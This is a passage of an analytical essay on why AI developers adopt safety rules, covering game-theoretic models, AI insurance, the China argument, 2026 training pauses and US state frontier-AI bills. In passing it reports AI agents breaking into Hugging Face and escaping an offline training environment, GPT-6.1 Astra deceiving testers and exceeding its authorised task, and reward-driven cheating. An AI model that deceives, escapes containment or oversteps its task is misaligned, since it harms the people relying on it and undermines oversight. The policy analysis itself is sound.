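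| Creator's model must reach 1.5 and specialist's product 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The standard of 1.6 lowers safety from 2 to 1.6, even though the product already exceeded it, because the creator can now add nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the standard. The stricter standards on both companies raise safety to 3 and leave both better off. As in the first game, where a binding rule helps both developers, each company is willing to do more if it knows that the other must too.

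Tsoy attributes the backfiring effect to Laufer and colleagues' simplified treatment of costs and bargaining, and the effect does not occur in Tsoy's model. Laufer and colleagues' model also has only one creator, so it does not cover rivalry between frontier developers. Still, it suggests that a developer's support for "regulation" could depend on what is being regulated. A model creator can profit from a rule on how other companies use AI and still resist a rule on the model itself.

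### When strangers pay for the accident

Market pressure for safety is weaker when the victims are not customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes product accidents, which harm customers, from non-product accidents, which harm other people. A customer can pay more for a safer chatbot, but a bystander harmed by an AI model that escaped from a laboratory did not choose that model. Trout asks whether insurers could supply the missing pressure.

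Insurers can inspect a company, charge it less for taking precautions, refuse to cover it, or pay for safety research that competitors would not fund individually. But insurance also makes carelessness cheaper for the company, which economists call moral hazard. According to Trout, insurance improves safety only when the insurer's pressure outweighs moral hazard. This is most likely when companies would otherwise take too little care.

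One reason developers take too little care is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is $100 million, so it would not spend $300 million a year to remove the risk. If the law required insurance for the full damage, the premium would have to average at least $500 million a year, and a discount for removing the risk could make the precaution worth buying.

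The amount of money a developer has can therefore affect whether it takes the precaution. With $40 billion in assets, the same developer would have an expected loss of $400 million and would take the precaution without insurance. Extra cash made no difference in the two-developer game because both companies could already cover their accident losses in full. Very large accidents could still cost more than even the richest developer owns.

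Competition can also undermine insurers, who may undercut one another and set premiums too low. Trout therefore proposes a legal requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned. Trout does not expect such an arrangement to appear without government intervention. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research.

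### The argument from China

US safety laws do not bind every rival, so a common argument against them is that they would slow American developers while Chinese companies carry on. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for slower AI development, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reported.

Suppose the game also includes such a rival, a foreign developer that is outside the rule and always skips safety. Its accidents hurt the two domestic developers whether or not they skip safety themselves, so these losses do not affect their view of the rule. The rule would still make each of them 15 better off, minus any revenue they lose to the foreign developer by being more careful. Foreign competition therefore weakens their reason to support the rule, but they should oppose it only if that lost revenue exceeds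 15 each.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, disputes the argument on national security grounds. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a country gains by giving up safety rules only if three assumptions all hold: the speed it gains produces a lasting lead, the rules would have slowed its companies substantially, and being first adds more to its security than losing the safeguards takes away.

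Abiri challenges the first assumption by noting how quickly Chinese developers caught up. On a public ranking of chatbots, the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though US private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly twelve times China's. Published research, leaks and employees who change jobs spread new techniques, so a country may give up safety for a lead that lasts only months.

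Those figures are from a period before AI contributed much to its own development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in model training as soon as 2027. If each model helps build a better one, a developer even a few months ahead could extend its lead before rivals copy its advances. Abiri's evidence about past convergence does not rule this out.

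Abiri's reply to the second assumption is stronger on China itself. Chinese law has required security assessments for generative AI services since 2023, and the technology company Baidu had to wait roughly six months to release its Ernie Bot. US developers are therefore competing against companies that are also subject to regulation. Once the authorities had standardised the paperwork, most leading Chinese models passed review within weeks.

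The evidence from finance is weaker. Companies that completed testing in a British regulator's supervised trial scheme attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but this may be because those companies were better prospects from the start. Abiri also accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing the costs that US banking reforms imposed on small banks.

On security, Abiri argues that a rushed developer may create dangerous capabilities that its adversaries soon acquire. If a model can help design a biological weapon, a theft or leak could endanger the country that built it. The value of the lead therefore depends on what the country can do with it before its adversaries catch up.

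Abiri also cites a 2024 game-theoretic model by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime, which covers the US, the EU, the UK, Russia and China. In that model, minimal regulation never gives consumers the best result, and strict regulation becomes the best choice when foreign competition is strong. This gives governments a reason to regulate, but it does not mean developers would welcome regulation, since consumers and companies can have opposite interests.

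The argument has nevertheless influenced policy in both countries. China dropped a general licensing requirement from the final version of its 2023 rules, which Abiri treats as partly a response to the race. In the United States, OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that state AI laws could weaken the economy and national security. By September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Chinese competition alone cannot explain why OpenAI opposed state rules in 2025 and welcomed a federal framework in 2026, because the company faced that competition in both years.

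### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree to limit how capable their models become. The proposal is a test of whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma, because if they do, they should want a limit that also binds their rivals.

Pachocki made the first proposal on 22 November, which was to measure a model's progress by its perplexity, an indicator of how well it predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models.

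Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that shared standards would let progress continue without putting more cautious developers at a competitive disadvantage. They added that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it often made safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. These are the two problems in the game: caution loses market share, and a developer cannot rely on its rivals' restraint if it cannot observe it.

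However, the September pause fits the game less well, because in the basic version a developer never takes precautions alone if they would set it back. OpenAI may have expected an accident to hurt it more than the delay would, or its leaders may have had reasons other than profit. Their support for a common limit could also come from fear of the technology or from a hope of raising rivals' costs.

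Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but argued that loss has serious weaknesses as the basis for a limit. It measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

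OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the following scores from Kaplan's comparison, with a higher capability score meaning a more capable model:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Developers would keep competing, and they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Computing thresholds can also miss capable models. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws.

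Even a good measure would need someone to check it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores because the company calculated them on its own internal code. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objected that scores from different developers are not directly comparable. Publishing scores without an agreed limit could also lead developers to take greater risks, as teams do in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race when they know more about their rivals' capabilities.

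OpenAI has not yet proposed a binding rule. It has named no first limit or date, and its text doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) points out that Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit would all have to accept the same measurements and restrictions. A developer gives up very little by supporting an unspecified limit. If the limit carried no penalty, each developer would still have a reason to break it.

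Anthropic's policy on using new models for research is better evidence because it includes numbers. The company has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable successors. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is sceptical of Anthropic's motives, reports that the company wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Anthropic is therefore asking for a legal delay at least four times as long as the one it accepts alone, which is what the game predicts when a delay is manageable if every company observes it but risky for one company alone.

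The blog's main objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps its promise, and that the company decides which work counts as exempt safety research. Kaplan's alternatives to a loss limit would partly address this. They include capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and external auditors working inside the company. Repeated cooperation requires each developer to know whether its rivals are keeping to an agreement. Such auditors could provide that information, but they could not penalise a developer that broke the agreement.

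## Why did developers adopt safety rules before the law required them?

The leading developers published their first safety frameworks within two months of a government summit on AI, so pressure from governments explains the timing better than revenue does. Anthropic, which published the first one, was far poorer than Google or Meta. Wealth also doesn't explain why some companies later gave up weeks or months of progress for safety, although their motives are harder to establish.

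### The first frameworks

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models for dangerous capabilities before release. They did not say how dangerous a model had to be before they would hold it back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed that developers decide this in advance through "responsible scaling policies".

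Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) traces to the biosafety standards of US laboratories. An ASL-2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but they would be no more reliable or detailed than the results of a web search. An ASL-3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use one. Anthropic promised to have stronger security and misuse safeguards ready for an ASL-3 model, and to pause training or delay release if it did not.

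Anthropic argued that its policy would give it a commercial reason to solve safety problems, because it could not build larger models until it did. It also hoped that rivals would copy the policy. Anthropic (2026) still describes its aim as risk governance that is "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

OpenAI referred more directly to governments in explaining its reasons. In a statement of 26 October 2023, six days before the first AI Safety Summit opened in Britain, OpenAI (2023) presented its planned Preparedness Framework as progress on the White House commitments. It published a draft on 18 December. Under the draft, OpenAI would rate models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if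 that risk was high or lower.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the next summit, in Seoul. The company defined "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm, and promised to test often enough to notice a model approaching one. It would then draw up a response plan, but it did not say in advance what the plan must contain. It called the framework exploratory and said that current models could not pose the risks the framework addressed.

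### The Seoul commitments, Meta and xAI

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025 and to define the level at which a severe risk would become "intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. Each company chose its own level, and there was no penalty for breaking the agreement.

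Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025. xAI published a draft on 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened.

| Developer | First framework | Resources at about that time | What follows if a model crosses a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | $41 million in revenue in 2023 | Pause until safeguards are ready |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Revenue of over $1 billion a year | No release above medium risk, no further development above high |
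| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Parent company's revenue of $307 billion in 2023 | A response plan |
| Meta | February 2025 | $165 billion in revenue in 2024 | No release at high risk, no further development at critical |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | About $12 billion raised in 2024 | Safeguards that keep test results within set limits |

Having the money was not enough to make a developer adopt safety rules first. Google and Meta adopted theirs after companies with a small fraction of their revenue, and Meta did so about nine months after Google. Some capital may still have helped make adoption possible, since Anthropic had investors' money to pay for testing.

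Meta's and xAI's frameworks were also weaker in important respects. Meta's thresholds covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model that merely matched existing tools did not reach them. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of human control over AI. xAI's draft applied only to future models, and the company missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final version. The version it published in August allowed a model to lie in just under half the cases in an honesty test called MASK.

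Part of the difference may come from how much a delay would have hurt each company. Meta gave away the weights of its leading models, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and a company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. A strict threshold could therefore have ended Meta's release strategy, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sold access to models that they could still modify or withdraw. Meta could thus have had more to lose from the same rule than Google, which was just as rich.

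xAI is hard to explain by a lack of concern. Its founder, Elon Musk, had warned about AI for years and supported California's SB 1047 in 2024. Backing a law for everyone while adopting weak rules oneself is what the two-developer game in the previous section predicts.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if its competitors do not match them. In the October 2024 version of its framework, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

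When OpenAI revised its safety rules in April 2025, it said it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It committed to first confirming that the risk had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic's reason was that its own safeguards would achieve little once a rival had made the same capability available. Whether that is true depends on the kind of harm. If a terrorist can get the same help with a weapon from a rival's model, a developer prevents nothing by blocking the request. But safeguards against accidents can reduce the total risk even if the rival has none. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by losing control of a model. If one adopts safeguards that reduce its own chance to 1%, the chance of at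 least one catastrophe falls from 19% to about 11%.

| | First developer has no safeguards | First developer has safeguards | Reduction in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival has safeguards** | 10.9% | 2.0% | 8.9 points |
| **Rival has none** | 19.0% | 10.9% | 8.1 points |

A developer's safeguards against accidents are worth nearly as much even if its rival has none. A careless rival is therefore a poor reason to relax them, unless they would slow the developer so much that the rival takes the lead.

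These clauses are strong evidence that competition holds safety back. The developers who wrote them expected that a rival's conduct might put them at too great a disadvantage to keep their own promises, and having more money would not change that.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do itself, and has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic promised a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and some external review, but dropped its general promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would delay development if it both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

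In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Jared Kaplan pointed to competition, telling *TIME* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while rivals pressed ahead. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the old promise was never as firm as many people assumed.

The revision is strong evidence against capacity to pay as a driver of safety rules. Anthropic weakened its central commitment even though its revenue had grown more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has the appendix on competitors.

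### Costly steps in 2026

Developers nonetheless took several expensive precautions that year.

| When | Developer | Step | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Held back Mythos | About four months |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
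| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model, from November to January | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's August pause. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its coming Astra model might reach the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might have such capabilities. Its own rules then required stronger safeguards before development could continue, as ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reported. This voluntary framework held back OpenAI's development, although OpenAI wrote the threshold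 and decided for itself whether Astra had reached it.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved training into more isolated environments, which caused "significant costs and delays", and that new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In a social media post quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Sam Altman said the field needed shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

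OpenAI paused frontier training in September after an agent in a supposedly offline training environment reached an outside chatbot. The company then used other AI agents to attack its training systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that allowed limited internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company restarted frontier training without internet access.

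GPT-6.1 Astra failed a different standard. It was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, and it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

Dario Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's six-week training delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

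The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a far smaller effect on the technology itself. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considers slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and smaller experiments can recover some of the lost time. The group expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for capabilities research. If the company kept to that wait throughout the period in which AI increasingly automates its own development, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later.

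The same gap makes the cost to Anthropic uncertain. If a new model adds 20% to revenue of $185 million a day, as assumed earlier, Anthropic loses about $1.6 billion if the next release slips by the full six weeks and about $110 million if it slips by three days. Anthropic can afford either amount, but losing some of its lead may matter more. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that holding back Mythos had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

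A lead over competitors may permit restraint in a way that money does not, though it does not make a developer use it for safety. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, the leader can take more precautions as its lead grows. Under Anthropic's revised policy, as *TIME* describes it, delay depends on the company being ahead.

### Weighing the motives

When a company takes precautions that could harm its business and no incident has forced it to, the simplest explanation is conviction. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release almost a week for further tests, despite pressure from competitors and while he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He called the decision "painful", according to Infobae. The tests found the model less dangerous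 than feared. The delay was short, but it came before Anthropic was rich and when looking slow could have hurt it.

Companies with similar fears behaved differently over time, and conviction does not explain why. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic offered in June 2026 to slow down only if every rival did the same, but by November it was delaying training alone. Its leaders' beliefs about AI had probably changed less in those five months than the company's circumstances, which included new security incidents and a stock market listing.

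Staff may be the most direct channel through which competition improves safety. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own success at recruiting, but OpenAI faced pressure from employees too. More than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown before OpenAI's August announcement. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that resignations and warnings from former researchers preceded a September staff meeting at which Altman discussed a joint pause with rivals.

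Rivalry seems to affect what developers promise more than what they do. After Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge on 12 September. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that they received less access than employees. OpenAI described the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

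Commercial self-interest could have been enough to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and for their customers, an agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions is a defective product. Self-interest explains less about safeguards against biological weapons, because few customers would notice if those safeguards were missing.

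Liability should put the most pressure on the richest companies, since a court can take more from them. In negligence law, a published framework can help show that a company took reasonable care, but it can also show that the company broke its own rules. Meta had more to lose than any developer except Google, yet its framework was late and comparatively weak, so fear of lawsuits cannot have been decisive for Meta. Some developers may also have hoped to limit liability through legislation. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from claims over catastrophic harm, but its policy chief, Chris Lehane, later said that the company had never backed that protection, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

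Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, eleven days after they began trading. The rise is weak evidence that investors rewarded caution, because index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close. Part of the news was also old, since Anthropic had already disclosed in its October filing that it was delaying pretraining for more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. The company had therefore made the decision before its shares were listed.

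OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to pause. By September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Pausing a training run frees chips to serve paying customers, which lowers the net cost of pausing. OpenAI did not give this as a reason, and the shortage does not explain why it cut off internet access or shelved a finished model.

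Developers may have adopted safety rules to **forestall legislation**, and the dates of the early frameworks fit that explanation. Governments were asking for commitments in 2023 and 2024, and a company that volunteered could argue that a statute was unnecessary. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (August 2026) reported OpenAI's slowdown alongside a threat of Senate action from Bernie Sanders. But a company trying to avoid legislation should not ask for it, as Amodei did in the essay that announced the delay. He called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, said that states should be free to go further in most areas, and opposed weakening developers' liability. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

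Government pressure is the best-supported explanation for when companies adopted the early frameworks. Conviction and competition for staff more plausibly explain why Anthropic went first and promised more. In 2026, incidents clearly prompted both of OpenAI's pauses. The reason for Anthropic's November delay is less certain, because conviction, concern for its reputation and the need to secure a valuable asset would all have been reasons to delay.

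### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

Law itself may be the reason for a more recent company policy, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The framework names California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but neither New York's law nor the Illinois bill, SB 315. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the Illinois House passed the bill on 27 May 2026, and OpenAI (2026) dated its announcement of the framework 28 May. The law firm Crowell & Moring mistakenly reported that OpenAI released the framework on the day of the vote and designed it to match the laws of all three states.

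The vote in Illinois is therefore poor evidence of why OpenAI adopted its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework's contents are better evidence, because OpenAI describes it there as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws. It also uses California's thresholds for a catastrophe and provides for a review at least every 12 months.

The new framework's list of risks shows the law's influence most clearly. OpenAI had voluntarily removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new framework restores the subject because the EU code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess, and the framework covers all four. OpenAI admits that its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage and has set no detailed risk tiers for it.

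OpenAI has kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The clause about rivals appears in that document but not in the new compliance framework. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, an arrangement thezvi criticises as one submission for the law and another "for real". A company can weaken its stricter promises much more easily if they appear only in a document that SB 53 does not make binding.

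## Why did some state bills become law while others failed?

The strictest frontier safety bills in California and New York both passed their legislatures, but the governors stopped or softened them. Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to replace its text with language close to California's new law, SB 53. SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 required less than SB 1047, and both had a leading developer's support. Money does not explain the difference, because the four bills applied mainly to the same few rich companies.

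### The four bills

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, final text (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| **Main duties** | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus an audit |
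| **Damage threshold** | $500 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Audit** | Annual | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Developers' positions** | OpenAI against; Anthropic in favour by the end | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted federal or EU commitments to count as compliance | OpenAI endorsed it after it passed | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour |
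| **Outcome** | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Signed July 2026 |

Published accounts disagree on several of these entries, but the texts of the laws settle the differences. A story on the Illinois signing carried by WTOP gave the damage threshold as $1 million, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets it at $1 billion. The same story reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* also lists audits among New York's requirements. The final New York text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not require audits. On outside evaluation, developers only have to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing their models. CSIS gives Illinois's usual deadline for reporting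 incidents as 15 days, but the Illinois act sets it at 72 hours.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Before training a model covered by SB 1047, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole model down, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that also reviews the earlier bill. After training, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train such a model.

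Fines for harm, or for an imminent risk to public safety, would have grown with the model's computing cost. At a cost of $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat. At $1 billion, it would have been $100 million and $300 million.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that biological weapons and similar threats are national security matters that the federal government should handle, rather than a state board or attorney general. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also warned that the bill could slow progress and drive companies out of California, according to *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*. Anthropic became more favorable to the bill after it was amended, but a year later was still objecting to "prescriptive technical mandates".

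Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, replied that the bill asked large developers only to do what they had already promised. They had promised to test their models and, in the Seoul commitments, to withhold dangerous ones, but each company judged the danger for itself. SB 1047 would have let the state go to court over whether a risk was unreasonable, so companies would no longer have had the final decision, even where the bill required only what they had promised.

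Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might well be warranted, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected to the bill's design. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of those large models, whether or not the setting was risky.

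The first objection cannot have been decisive, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The second fits his decisions better, because SB 53 has no safety standard of its own, no shutdown requirement, and no ban on release. CSIS reports that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have considered SB 1047 too burdensome.

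### How SB 53 lost its stricter parts

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, about three months after the veto and before the group had finished. When the report came out in June, he revised the bill to follow many of its recommendations. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. So a legislator and campaigners drove the bill, not the companies.

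The companies and their trade groups had more influence on the text. The bill changed as follows between its first hearing in the Assembly's privacy committee, in the summer of 2025, and its final version:

| | Summer 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | $100 million | $500 million |
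| Power to change who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes all these changes to "opposition concerns" but does not record who asked for each one. The organised opposition included the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet (a coalition of technology executives). These three wrote jointly that the September amendments had improved the bill, but they still opposed it without further changes.

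The cut in the penalty shows that affordability had little to do with the negotiations. For any developer above the new revenue threshold, a $10 million fine would have been at most 2% of annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2%. For Anthropic, which had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, the higher fine would have been about 0.2%. Every company that still faced the full duties could have paid $10 million. The Chamber, CCIA and TechNet still called $1 million excessive, because a company might have to pay it for a mistake in its paperwork. They were objecting that the fine was out of proportion to the violation, which a company could argue whatever its revenue.

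They did not get everything they wanted. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could impose a penalty, but legislators did not add this. They also wanted the bill to cover risky models whatever the developer's size, pointing to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newsom's expert group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, but legislators kept the revenue threshold.

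In August 2025, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* proposed instead that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed either the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI (2025) argued that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, because the tests require secret information and security expertise. The final law adopted only a small part of this proposal. California's emergency office may accept federal rules in place of the state's if they are at least as strict, but the law has no similar provision for the EU code.

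In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It also argued that, without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is the demand for a common rule that the two-developer game predicts. But Anthropic was already doing most of what the bill required, so the letter is weak evidence of how much it would give up to bind its rivals.

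### New York moves towards California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. The version it passed was much closer to SB 1047. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes that version clause by clause.

| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE after the governor's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
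| Cheaper models distilled from frontier models | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | Not covered separately |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Casualties that define the worst harms | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

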